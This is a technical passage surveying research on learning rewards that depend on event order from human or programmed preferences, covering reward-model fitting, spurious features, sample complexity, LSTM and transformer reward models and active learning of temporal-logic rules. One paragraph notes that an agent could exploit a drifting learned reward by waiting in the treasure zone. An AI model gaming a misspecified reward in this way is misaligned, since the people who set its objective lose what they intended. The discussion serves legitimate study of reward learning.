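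Comparing ga with ag can't change the learned rewards, but other comparisons can. Suppose the judge also compares ga with aa 30 times and with gg 10 times, and always picks ga. Let $d=r(g)-r(a)$. The formula gives ga a probability of $\sigma(d)$ against aa and $\sigma(-d)$ against gg, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The best fit is $\sigma(d)=30/40$, so $d=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. This makes garbage worth more than an apple, so the run with the highest return is gg, which the judge rejected every time. If the same judge, with the same taste, made 10 comparisons against aa and 30 against gg, the best fit would give aa the highest return, because the mix of questions changed.

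A reward model can also give credit to something the judge doesn't care about. Suppose we have 100 comparisons between a run with the right order and a run with the same events in the wrong order. In 80 of them, only the wrongly ordered run includes a step outside the agent's orchard, and in the other 20 only the rightly ordered run does. The judge looks only at the order. A model that adds up scores can reduce its loss by learning a penalty $w$ for trespass, and the best fit is $\sigma(w)=0.8$, or $w\approx 1.39$. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.500, and the model predicts 80 percent of the choices correctly without having learned anything about order. If a later agent tends to trespass on its way to the garbage, so that the proportions are reversed, the same model will be right only 20 percent of the time.

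Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, produced errors of this sort on purpose. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the cubes' colours for the test. A reward model trained only on picking up cubes chose the right trajectory in 98 percent of pairs before the swap and in 54 percent after it. With camera images as input, the figures were 83 and 17 percent. Since 17 percent is far below chance, the model seems to have been mostly following the colour.

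Their remedy, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and a neural network does the same for each trajectory. The program splits each trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a remainder at right angles to it. Training then pushes the model to use the part along the reason to explain the choice. In the stricter of two variants, training also pushes the two remainders to contribute equally to their trajectories' scores. The table compares this variant with a model that learned the same tasks without reasons.

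| Test after the colour change | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube (numerical input, two training tasks) | 60% | 82% |
| Placing a cube (numerical input, two training tasks) | 82% | 94% |
| Pulling a cube (numerical input, four training tasks) | 91% | 86% |
| Picking up a cube (images, four training tasks) | 53% | 96% |
| Pulling a cube (images, four training tasks) | 59% | 98% |
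| Pushing an object in front of a misleading background | 37% | 71% |

Reasons helped in most tests. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, the models without ReCouPLe improved only marginally, while ReCouPLe, which learns from the reasons, reached 91 percent on picking. It still reached 78 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

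Programs, not people, generated both the choices and the reasons in these tests. The misleading features were colours, and a single state can show size. Order would be harder for ReCouPLe, because it builds a trajectory's vector by adding up one vector per step. If the state doesn't record past events, ga and ag have the same vector and therefore the same part along any reason, so the two runs would tie even if a judge explained every choice with "because the garbage came first".

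Adding a few large cubes of the other colour to the data could in principle fix the robot's colour problem, because the model could already represent size. A model that adds up single steps can't represent order, so more data wouldn't help it in the same way. In the trespass example, 20 of the 100 comparisons contradicted the false explanation, but the program still learned it because it couldn't represent the true one.

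### Too many histories

A reward that depends on the whole history can capture rules about sequences, but there are many more values to learn. With $k$ state-action pairs and runs of $T$ steps, a single-step reward has $k$ values, while a reward that gives every full-length history a separate value can have up to $k^T$. An agent with 36 positions and four moves has 144 state-action pairs, so for runs of 30 steps the limit is $144^{30}$, or about $6\times10^{64}$. Most of those sequences are impossible because the agent can't jump across the grid, but four choices at each of 30 steps still allow about $10^{18}$ runs from a single starting position.

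Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, consider the same $k^T$ trajectories but let the reward differ from step to step, which gives it $kT$ entries (4,320 in the example). They ask how well such a reward can reproduce a judge's ranking of whole trajectories. They assign each trajectory a utility consistent with the ranking and look for the rewards whose sums come closest to these utilities, measured by the total squared error $\eta$.

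In the two-step orchard, let ga have a utility of 1 and the other three runs 0. The closest sums are 0.75 for ga, 0.25 for gg and aa, and −0.25 for ag, so each is off by 0.25 and $\eta$ is 0.25. The approximation does no harm here because ga still comes first. However, this reward includes a clock, which was enough for two steps but not for three with idle steps. If the rewards must be the same at both steps, the closest sums are 0.25 for all four runs, and the judge's preference for ga is lost.

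Drago and colleagues prove that optimising the approximate utility loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$ in true utility, where $\eta$ is the total squared error over all trajectories. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this bound is informative only when $\eta$ is below 0.25. For trajectories of twenty steps with three possible events at each step, the average squared error would have to be below $10^{-10}$. The theorem therefore guarantees little about long trajectories, although the real loss may be much smaller than the bound.

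### One answer for a whole run

A comparison of two entire runs gives the program at most one bit of information. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, point out that this bit does not show how much better the preferred run was or which steps made it better. The comparison gives even less information when one run is far better, because the judge's choice is nearly certain in advance. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge prefers the better run with probability above 99.99 percent whether the returns differ by 10 or by 12, so the judge's choices would hardly ever distinguish the two cases.

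People can give more precise feedback by comparing single states. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these comparisons can be easy to collect, because a person looks at one frame instead of a whole video, and that they give a richer training signal. They suit criteria that depend only on the present state, but someone applying a rule about the order of events has to watch longer stretches and give vaguer answers.

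Short clips are a compromise that can mislead the judge. Suppose that in a run of 30 steps the agent picks up garbage at step 5 and its first apple at step 15. Of the run's 19 possible 12-step clips, 12 show the agent picking up the apple, but only two of those also show it picking up the garbage. In the other ten, the agent seems to go straight for the apple even though it followed the rule. A judge who marks it down is applying the rule correctly to what the clip shows, so the program receives a wrong label however careful the judge is.

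*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) deals with the other end of the clip. People see partial trajectories because whole ones can contain too much to take in, and they may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip stops. The paper's model therefore adds a value $V(s_T)$ for the final state $s_T$ to the sum of rewards within the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,u_t)+V(s_T)$$

This accounts for what happens after the clip, but the formula has no term for what happened before it. If the final state doesn't record whether the agent picked up any garbage, $V$ doesn't reflect it either. Showing the judge a short list of earlier events with each clip would help, but the reward model would need the same list.

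Sometimes a judge can't choose between two runs, for example when one has the right order but includes a trespass and the other has no trespass but the wrong order. Researchers often discard such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the judge answer "better", "worse", "equal" or "incomparable", which raises the maximum information per answer from one bit to two. An answer of "incomparable" also shows that two of the judge's objectives conflict in that pair.

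Allowing judges to answer "incomparable" makes fitting harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the clear cases sensibly can have a convex loss in the difference between utilities. A convex loss has no misleading low points, so a program that keeps reducing it reaches the best fit. Without convexity, the program may stop at a worse fit, and for this reason their bound on the error includes a term that doesn't vanish. Their analysis also concerns judges who see a real conflict, whereas someone might call two clips incomparable because the beginning is missing.

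### How many comparisons are enough?

For additive rewards, the theory is fairly encouraging. Every comparison is evidence about the same small set of single-step rewards, so a program can combine answers about many different runs to work out what each step is worth. Pavlovic and colleagues prove that one bit per comparison is enough to approach the best policy. They assume that the reward is a sum over steps and changes smoothly between similar state-action pairs, and they measure *regret*, the total shortfall compared with the best policy. After $K$ comparisons, and leaving out logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

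$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}$$

where $\beta>1$ is larger for smoother rewards. The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall per comparison goes to zero. It may go there slowly. With $\beta=2$, the guaranteed average shrinks as $K^{-1/12}$, and halving it takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. For extremely smooth rewards, four times as many are enough. These are guarantees for the worst case, and a program may learn faster in practice.

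In *LEASE* (2024), an analysis of learning from a fixed collection of comparisons, the number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the effective number of reward functions in the model's class. If each entry in a reward function can take one of ten values, there are $10^k$ single-step rewards, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $k$. There are $10^{k^T}$ rewards with a separate entry for every history, and the logarithm is proportional to $k^T$. With three events and ten steps, $k$ is 3 and $k^T$ is 59,049, so if the same formula held for both classes, the guarantee would require almost 20,000 times as many labels for the second.

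*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) covers both cases, with one utility function for single state-action pairs and another for whole trajectories. In the general version of the trajectory case, two trajectories that differ in one step out of ten can have unrelated utilities, so an answer about one gives no information about the other. The paper also requires the agent to have produced both trajectories in a comparison. The most useful pair for learning a rule about order would contain the same events in two orders, but an agent in training may never produce such a pair.

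*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates that ranking $K$ entirely unrelated options takes on the order of $K\log K$ comparisons if the program chooses its questions well and the answers are reliable. If the program draws pairs at random, it may have to wait until nearly every pair has come up, because only a direct comparison can settle which of two neighbours in a ranking is better. If the 59,049 possible ten-step runs are treated as unrelated options, a full ranking takes at least 850,000 yes-or-no answers, or more than 900 hours at four seconds each. With random pairs, the number of answers is in the tens of billions.

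The orchard judge only passes or fails each run, so the program doesn't need a full ranking. But if the verdict on one run can't help predict the verdict on another, the program still needs a verdict on all 59,049. Drago and colleagues (2025) assume that the ranking of trajectories is already known and leave the number of comparisons needed to learn it for future work. No better result is possible for arbitrary rankings, because a ranking without structure contains too much information for so few bits. A useful figure for the number of comparisons therefore requires an assumption about how runs resemble one another.

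### Many rules fit the same choices

Suppose the judge prefers ga to ag, and the program has a model that can represent the reason. At least three simple rules explain the choice, and they disagree about longer runs:

| Rule | ga | ag | nga | nag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some garbage comes before the first apple, and there is an apple in the end | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The first step is garbage | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
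| The first step is not an apple | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

More labels for ga and ag don't help, but one comparison of nga with nag does. A judge with the rule in the top row prefers nga, while the two runs tie under either of the other rules. So choosing questions that separate rival rules helps much more than asking many questions, but it works only for rules already among the program's candidates.

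There are always more possible rules about sequences than about states. With three events and three steps, there are 27 possible runs and $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, ways to divide them into passes and fails. After the judge has labeled 20 runs, 128 of these rules still fit. Each of the seven remaining runs passes under half of those rules and fails under the other half, so a program that treats all rules as equally plausible has learned nothing about the runs it hasn't seen.

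The same problem occurs in a debate about AI safety. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) argues that a rational agent need not pursue goals in the ordinary sense. For any policy, we can define a utility function $U(h,u)$ that is 1 if the policy would take action $u$ after history $h$ and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this utility because it earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less. This works even for a robot that only twitches. (If a run can end early, the utility should drop to 0 for good after the first deviation. Otherwise the agent might deviate once to make the run longer and collect more points.) AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates the point that any behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that exact history above all others.

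For reward learning, the argument means that for any set of consistent choices, some history-based reward fits them, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the program has found the judge's rule. Shah also remarks that utility functions over states, which are less flexible, can't capture everything people care about. Both problems make a rule about order hard to learn, because a reward over single states can't express the rule, while a reward over unrestricted histories can express it along with every other rule.

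Unseen runs become predictable again if the program is biased toward simple rules. Shah allows for something similar. He writes that a utility function an agent represents explicitly must be relatively simple, and that simple ones seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his post, accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Reward models are also likely to be simple in practice, because no computer can store a separate entry for each of $10^{64}$ histories.

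Such a preference can have a large effect. Suppose the program is limited to rules that a machine with at most four memory states can check. With three events, there are $4^{12}\cdot 2^4=2^{28}$ ways to fill in the machine's moves and final verdicts. By a standard result of learning theory, about 450 correct verdicts on randomly drawn runs are then enough to ensure, with a probability of at least 95 percent, that every machine that agrees with all of them will be wrong on at most 5 percent of new runs drawn in the same way. This number doesn't depend on the length of the runs. A neural network with a memory also has a preference for some rules over others, but it is harder to describe.

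However, the right rule isn't always the simplest. The judge's rule needs four memory states, while "the first step is garbage" and "the first step is not an apple" need three each. Comparing nga with nag rules out both. But "some apple follows some garbage", the loosest reading of the instruction, also needs only three, and it matches the judge's rule on every run in the table. The two rules differ on runs such as aga, where the agent takes an apple, clears some garbage and takes another apple. A program that prefers fewer memory states will rank the looser rule above the judge's until someone asks the judge about such a run.

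Even a complete and correct ranking of runs can leave the best policy undecided when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the judge ranks the right order without trespass first, the right order with trespass second, and the wrong order last. In an example from Drago and colleagues, adapted to the orchard, one policy leads to the best outcome in half of runs and the middle outcome in the other half. Another leads to the best outcome in 80 percent of runs and the worst in 20 percent. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher expected utility, at 3.2 compared with 3. With utilities of 4, 2 and −2, which express the same ranking, it has the lower expected utility, at 2.8 compared with 3.

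The Bradley-Terry formula gets around this by inferring the strength of a preference from how often people contradict themselves. This requires repeated or overlapping comparisons and the right formula for human error. Watching an expert act instead of asking for comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies people who apply a curved utility to their total reward, as cautious gamblers do, and constructs two utilities that explain the same demonstrations equally well. In a new environment with different rewards, the two utilities lead to different actions from the first step.

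## Can a neural network learn what the judge remembers?

A neural network with a memory is a compromise between a hand-written reward machine and a separate score for every history. It processes a run step by step and learns from the judge's verdicts what to store about the past and how much reward to give. When the judge is a program, such networks can recover simple rules about sequences quite accurately. With human judges, they often train better agents than single-step reward models, but it is much less clear that memory is the reason.

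### Rewards with a learned memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return of a run as

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,u_t,m_{t+1}),\qquad m_{t+1}=\delta(m_t,s_t,u_t)$$

The function $\delta$ updates the memory state $m$ after each step, and $R$ gives a reward that can depend on the updated memory. A reward machine has the same structure, but its designer supplies $\delta$, $R$ and the starting memory, whereas the network has to learn all three from examples. Each example is a whole run with a single return from the judge, and training minimises the squared difference between that return and the predicted one.

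This is a case of *multiple instance learning*, in which examples are grouped into bags and only the bags have labels. Here each run is a bag, and its steps are the examples, in a fixed order. The network never receives the correct reward for any single step.

For the memory, Early and colleagues use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers. Learned gates control how much of the old list it keeps and how much new information it adds. The researchers compare three LSTM designs with a single-step model:

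- The *embedding-space LSTM* reads the whole run and predicts the return from the final memory. To get the reward for one step, it predicts a return from the memory just before the step and another from the memory just after it, and takes the difference.
- The *instance-space LSTM* predicts a reward from the memory after every step and adds these rewards up, so training works on the step rewards directly.
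- The *skip-connection LSTM* does the same, but the part that predicts the reward also receives the current step directly. The memory then has to hold only what matters from the past.
- The *single-step baseline* predicts each reward from the current state and action alone and adds the rewards up.

### Five tasks with something to remember

In the first four tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state contains only its position. The fifth is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a program controls a landing craft.

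| Task | What earns reward | What the memory must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in the treasure zone, −1 up to step 50 and +1 afterwards | The time |
| Moving | Each step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | The zone's position and direction |
| Key | Each step in the treasure zone after a visit to the key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Each step in the treasure zone, in proportion to the charge the agent has built up | The charge, from 0 to 1 |
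| Lunar Lander | Up to 50 steps on the landing pad, then hovering above it | The number of steps on the pad |

Keeping track of time would be enough for the first two tasks, but the other three depend on what the agent did earlier. The Key task is most like the orchard example, with the key in place of garbage and the treasure in place of apples. Visiting the treasure before collecting the key earns no reward but doesn't prevent the agent from earning it later, so the task matches the loosest reading of "garbage, then apples".

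Four made-up runs show what the network can work out from labels in the Key task:

| Run | What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 steps in the key zone, later 10 in the treasure zone | 10 |
| B | 10 steps in the treasure zone, later 2 in the key zone | 0 |
| C | 2 steps in the key zone, later 4 in the treasure zone | 4 |
| D | 2 steps in the key zone, none in the treasure zone | 0 |

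If runs A and B pass through the same positions in opposite orders, a single-step model must predict the same return for both. For these two runs alone, its best prediction is 5, which is off by 5 for each.

An LSTM can separate them, but run A alone leaves several explanations open. The network could give 5 points for each step in the key zone, or 1 point for each step in the treasure zone regardless of what came before. Runs C and D rule out the first, and run B rules out the second. The remaining simple explanation is 1 point for each step in the treasure zone after a visit to the key zone.

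To express this, the network has to change its memory in the key zone and keep the change until the agent reaches the treasure. It can learn to do this because what it stores in the key zone affects the later memory updates, and through them the error in the predicted return. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm traces this effect backwards through the updates and adjusts the gates slightly.

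### How accurate were the learned rewards?

For each of the first four tasks, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 varied runs from random movements. They then measured the mean squared error of the predicted returns on runs they had held back for testing:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step baseline | 131 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
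| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.22 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.31 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

In the Timer task, an error of 131 means the baseline was typically wrong by about 11 points, while the skip-connection LSTM was wrong by less than one. The Lunar Lander figures are for returns divided by 100 and cover only the best five of ten training attempts for each design. Most of the other attempts got stuck at an error of about 2.1, little better than the baseline.

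A network can predict the total reward well and still divide it wrongly among the steps. In the Timer task, the instance-space LSTM predicted returns far better than the baseline, but its error for single steps was larger (0.263 compared with 0.217). The embedding-space LSTM, whose step rewards were never used in training, had a step error of 102 in the same task. The skip-connection LSTM predicted both returns and step rewards well in the four square-world tasks, but in Lunar Lander its step error was almost the same as the baseline's.

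To test how much the networks depend on correct labels, Early and colleagues swapped the labels of some runs in the first four tasks. The skip-connection LSTM usually remained the most accurate. On every measure except the step error in the Timer task, at least 30 percent of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the baseline did with correct labels.

### Why the agent needs the memory too

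As with a reward machine, the agent has to see the memory state. When the agent is halfway between the key and the treasure, its position doesn't show which one it should go to next. Early and colleagues therefore give the agent both the state of the world and the network's memory state at every step.

Agents trained on the true reward without any memory state did poorly. Agents with the skip-connection LSTM's rewards and memory came closest to the performance of agents with the true reward and the true memory, and outperformed them in the Timer and Lunar Lander tasks.

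In Lunar Lander, the learned reward worked better for training than the true one, partly because it was inaccurate. The task rewards every position in the hovering zone equally, but the network gave more reward for the upper half, where the craft was less likely to drop out of the zone. Only the agents with this design learned to hover reliably. An agent can therefore score highly under the judge's rule after training on a reward function that differs from that rule.

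A program computed every label in these experiments as an exact return for each run, which is far more informative than the usual comparisons. Early and colleagues also knew what the memory had to hold, so they could limit it to two numbers. In Lunar Lander, the training examples came from agents already trained on the true reward, and nobody would have that reward if the purpose were to learn it from a person. The researchers acknowledge that tests with human labels were still to come.

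### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, took up that problem. Their network learns from people's choices between two clips of 100 steps, each lasting three seconds. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and gives each clip the score

$$S(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip, including later steps. The difference between two clips' scores replaces the difference in returns in the Bradley-Terry formula. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the usual single-step model.

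The weights come from *attention*, a method for letting one part of a sequence draw on another. The transformer first turns each step, together with the steps before it, into a list of numbers. From this list, the network computes the reward $\hat r_t$ and two further lists, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$ (no relation to the key in the task above). The product $q_i\cdot k_t$ expresses how relevant step $t$ is to step $i$. For each step $i$, the softmax function turns these products into shares that add up to 1, and the weight of step $t$ is its average share:

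$$w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}$$

Suppose a clip has two steps, and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first query and 0.7 and 0.3 for the second. The weights are the averages, 0.8 and 0.2. With rewards of 1 and −1, the clip scores 0.6, although the rewards add up to zero.

Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit people's choices, and train the agent on $\hat r_t$ alone. This could matter because different rewards can produce the same score. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 1.6 and −0.4 also give 0.6, but an agent trained on these rewards would receive a total reward of 1.2 from the clip instead of 0. We can't tell which version is right from the judge's choice between clips.

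### Results with human judges

The researchers themselves were the judges in these experiments. They gave between 100 and 1,000 answers for each dataset, following written instructions such as "mark down a robot that falls or walks away from the goal". The agents then trained on a fixed collection of recorded runs, using rewards from the learned model.

Kim and colleagues compared their network with a single-step model and with the skip-connection LSTM, which they adapted to learn from comparisons. They repeated the tests with a programmed judge that adds up the task's own single-step rewards. Each score below is an average over four datasets. For mazes and locomotion, 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successes.

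| Task | Judge | Single-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Mazes | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Locomotion | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Locomotion | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer had the best average in all three groups. In locomotion it matched the score of 84 achieved by agents trained on the task's own reward. The LSTM, which had done well with exact returns from a program, was only slightly better than the single-step model in the mazes and worse with the robot arm.

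The maze results are poor evidence that people were judging by the past. The programmed judge does not use the past, so a single-step model could in principle have represented that judge exactly. Yet Preference Transformer led by 24 points with the program's labels, nearly as much as the 29 points with people's labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that history helps the network produce rewards that are easier to learn from, which would be useful whether or not the judge considers history.

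The locomotion results look more like evidence of memory, since the advantage over the single-step model appears only with human labels. But about 18 of the 21 points come from one dataset of a hopping robot, on which the single-step model scored 12 and Preference Transformer scored 85. People also disagreed with the program for reasons unrelated to order. In one example, the program preferred a robot that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, and a judge can see that it has flipped from a single frame.

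The double backflip is a better example of memory. The researchers used 300 comparisons to teach the hopping robot to turn over twice in one jump, but a robot with a single-step reward failed to learn it. The reward has to account for how many times the robot has turned, which may not be clear from a single step because the second turn can look just like the first.

### Agents without a memory

In the main tests, the agents chose actions from the current state alone. Their rewards could depend on the past, but they had no record of it. Their strong performance suggests that the current state was usually enough to choose a good action. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which the right action depends on something the agent did much earlier.

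Kim and colleagues also tried giving the agent some history by showing it the reward the network had predicted for the previous step. The average for Preference Transformer fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 in locomotion. They attribute the drop to the training algorithm, whose settings were tuned for agents without a memory. A single past reward is also a poor substitute for a memory state. In the Key task, for example, the last reward is 0 all the way to the treasure, whether or not the agent has the key.

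The reward network's memory is also short, because it receives only the last 100 steps while the agent is being trained. If the agent in the orchard picked up garbage 150 steps before its first apple, the network would have no record of it by the time the agent reached the apple. The LSTM of Early and colleagues, by contrast, updates its memory from the start of the run and can in principle keep a fact for as long as necessary.

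### What later comparisons found

The first larger check was less favourable. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a collection of tests with crowdsourced labels, compares a single-step network with a transformer on nine locomotion datasets. In one set of results, the transformer averaged 52.1 and the single-step network 50.9 when a program gave the labels. When people gave the labels, the averages were 55.7 and 50.1. The transformer's whole advantage with human labels could come from one dataset, again recordings of the hopping robot, on which it scored 53.0 and the single-step network scored 1.8.

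*Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the comparison with programmed labels. The two models scored within one point of each other on six of the nine datasets. On the hopping-robot recordings, where the earlier gap was large, both scored about 2. The paper's own method scored about 95 there, so the labels contained enough information for a good reward.

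More complicated reward networks may not be necessary. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) learn the long-term value of actions directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. They report results competitive with those of transformers and other history-dependent rewards.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison, and its results are more encouraging. It tests a single-step model, the same kind of model with a filter for unreliable labels, and two newer transformers. One, PrefMMT, processes states and actions separately before combining them. The other, PrefMoE, adds several reward predictors and mixes them differently for each clip, because judges may apply different criteria. A hundred people labelled the locomotion and maze clips, and ten labelled the robot-arm clips.

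| Task | Single-step | Single-step with filter | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (2 datasets) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The transformers did better on average in every group, so the general pattern from 2023 held with other judges and newer networks. The comparison did not include Preference Transformer. The single-step model scored highest in one task, closing a window, but by only one point. About half of PrefMMT's lead over the single-step model in locomotion again comes from the hopping robot's recordings.

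When Yuan and colleagues added noise by reversing a further 30 percent of the locomotion labels, the filtered single-step model overtook PrefMMT, 59.8 to 57.0. PrefMoE stayed ahead of both. Yuan and colleagues' discussion of individual tasks is less reliable than their averages, since they describe PrefMMT as narrowly ahead in the medium maze, but their table lists 60.4 for PrefMMT and 65.1 for PrefMoE.

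Yuan and colleagues attribute the advantage to people's attention to patterns over time. For example, a burst of speed may look good but lead to a fall. However, a single-step model can penalise the fall when it happens, so this example doesn't require memory. The transformers also differ from the single-step network in many ways besides their access to earlier steps. A fairer test would train the same transformer twice on the same human choices, once with the earlier steps hidden.

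### Feedback before the end of a run

*RLAF* (2025) also uses a programmed judge, but the agent learns from comparisons instead of exact returns. A finite automaton that tracks the order of subtasks compares pieces of runs, for example by how many subtasks the agent has completed and how far it is from the next. The paper reports that agents learned effective behaviour from these comparisons, often better than with reward machines. The automaton's comparisons reflect progress through the subtasks, but when a person only says which run was better, the program has to discover the stages itself.

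*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies how much such feedback along the way can help. In its model, the judge has an internal state, such as a mood, a level of confidence or the memory state of a reward machine, that changes during the run and that the program can't observe. The paper proves that knowing the average reward that follows from each visible history is enough to choose a policy, so the program doesn't need to recover the judge's state.

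One of their examples is a combination lock that clicks at each digit only if all the digits so far are correct. A ten-digit lock that gave no sign until it opened would have ten billion combinations to try, but with reliable clicks, a hundred attempts are always enough. A judge in the orchard could do something similar by saying after each pickup whether the agent has already broken a rule. The program would then learn that ag went wrong at the first step, not only that it was worse than ga.

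Kausik and colleagues also show that a program can learn without treating every history as a separate state, though their guarantees depend on how varied the possible rewards are.

### Testing the memory directly

Besides measuring average errors, Early and colleagues wrote special test runs for each task and tracked the network's memory during them. In the Key task, the best network handled three of the four runs correctly, including one where the agent passed through the treasure zone before fetching the key. In the fourth, the agent went to the treasure without the key and stayed there. The network's memory slowly drifted until it resembled its memory when the agent has the key, and the network began to give reward.

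The researchers suspect that the training data caused this. Half of the 5,000 runs reached the treasure after the key, a quarter collected the key but never reached the treasure afterwards, and a quarter never collected the key. Nobody had made sure that the last group included long stays in the treasure zone, so a long stay nearly always meant that the agent had the key, and the network could treat it as a sign of having the key. The average error in this task was very small because runs with a long stay but no key were so rare.

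An agent in training could produce them much more often. Going for the key first still earned more reward, so the drift may not have led the agents to wait in the treasure zone in this task. If the key had been far away or hard to reach, waiting there might have been the better strategy under the learned reward.

Kim and colleagues instead examined their network's attention weights. In two maze clips, the weights rose when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, which a person would probably notice. But a high weight doesn't show what information the network took from the event or whether the event will affect the reward much later. In a separate blind comparison, the researchers preferred the behaviour of agents trained with Preference Transformer to that of agents trained with the other two models. This is good evidence that the learned reward was useful, but it doesn't show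 which rule the network learned, because agents can behave well under several different rules.

Early and colleagues could recognise the drift as an error because they had written the rule themselves. When the judge is a human, the judge has to say whether the network is wrong. In the orchard, the agent could wait for twenty steps in one test run and then take an apple without clearing any garbage. In other runs, it could clear the garbage long before taking an apple, or take an apple both before and after clearing it. If the judge and the network disagree about these runs, the network has learned a different rule, even if it predicted the judge's earlier choices well.

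## Can the rule be learned as an explicit formula?

A neural network stores its rule across thousands of weights, so a judge can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Other programs learn a formula or an automaton that people can read, check and correct.

Some of these programs are *passive*, meaning that they receive a fixed set of labelled runs and look for a small formula that agrees with every label. For example, if the orchard judge has accepted ga and nga and rejected ag and nag, the judge's rule, (¬a U g) ∧ F a, fits these labels. But so does F G a, which only requires the run to end with an apple. If we count operators and events, with a negated event as one item, F G a has size 3 and the judge's rule has size 6, so a passive learner that prefers small formulas would return the wrong one.

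Learning from demonstrations alone is harder, because an expert shows only acceptable runs. The demonstrations ga and nga also fit "there is an apple", and even a formula that is always true. The program therefore has to favor strict rules over lenient ones, but if it favors them too strongly, it will accept only the runs it has already seen. If the demonstrator also accepts or rejects the agent's own attempts, the program can learn which runs the rule excludes.

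An *active* learner chooses which runs to ask a teacher about, so it can pick runs that distinguish between the rules it is still considering.

### Asking about the runs that matter

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents an active learner for LTLf formulas. The teacher first accepts or rejects a few runs. The learner then lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with these labels, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis. Next, it picks another formula from the list and searches for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.

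The teacher labels this run, which proves either the hypothesis or the rival wrong. The program discards the wrong formula and every other formula on the list that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis was wrong, the rival replaces it. If the two formulas agree on every run, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking the teacher for a label. Once no rivals are left, the program adds larger formulas and continues up to a maximum size.

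With only three candidates, two questions settle the orchard rule:

| Candidate | Meaning | Size | Run a | Run aga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F G a | The run ends with an apple | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| F(g ∧ F a) | Some apple follows some garbage | 5 | Fail | Pass |
| (¬a U g) ∧ F a | Some garbage comes before the first apple, and there is an apple in the end | 6 | Fail | Fail |

All three fit the four labels above. The first two label a run of a single apple differently. The judge rejects that run, which eliminates F G a. The remaining two label aga differently, and the judge rejects it too, which leaves only the judge's rule. The real list would be much longer and take more questions.

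To find a separating run, the program tries events one at a time and works out what the rest of the run must still do to satisfy each formula. It stops as soon as the run so far satisfies one formula and not the other. Because it tries short runs first, it finds a shortest one.

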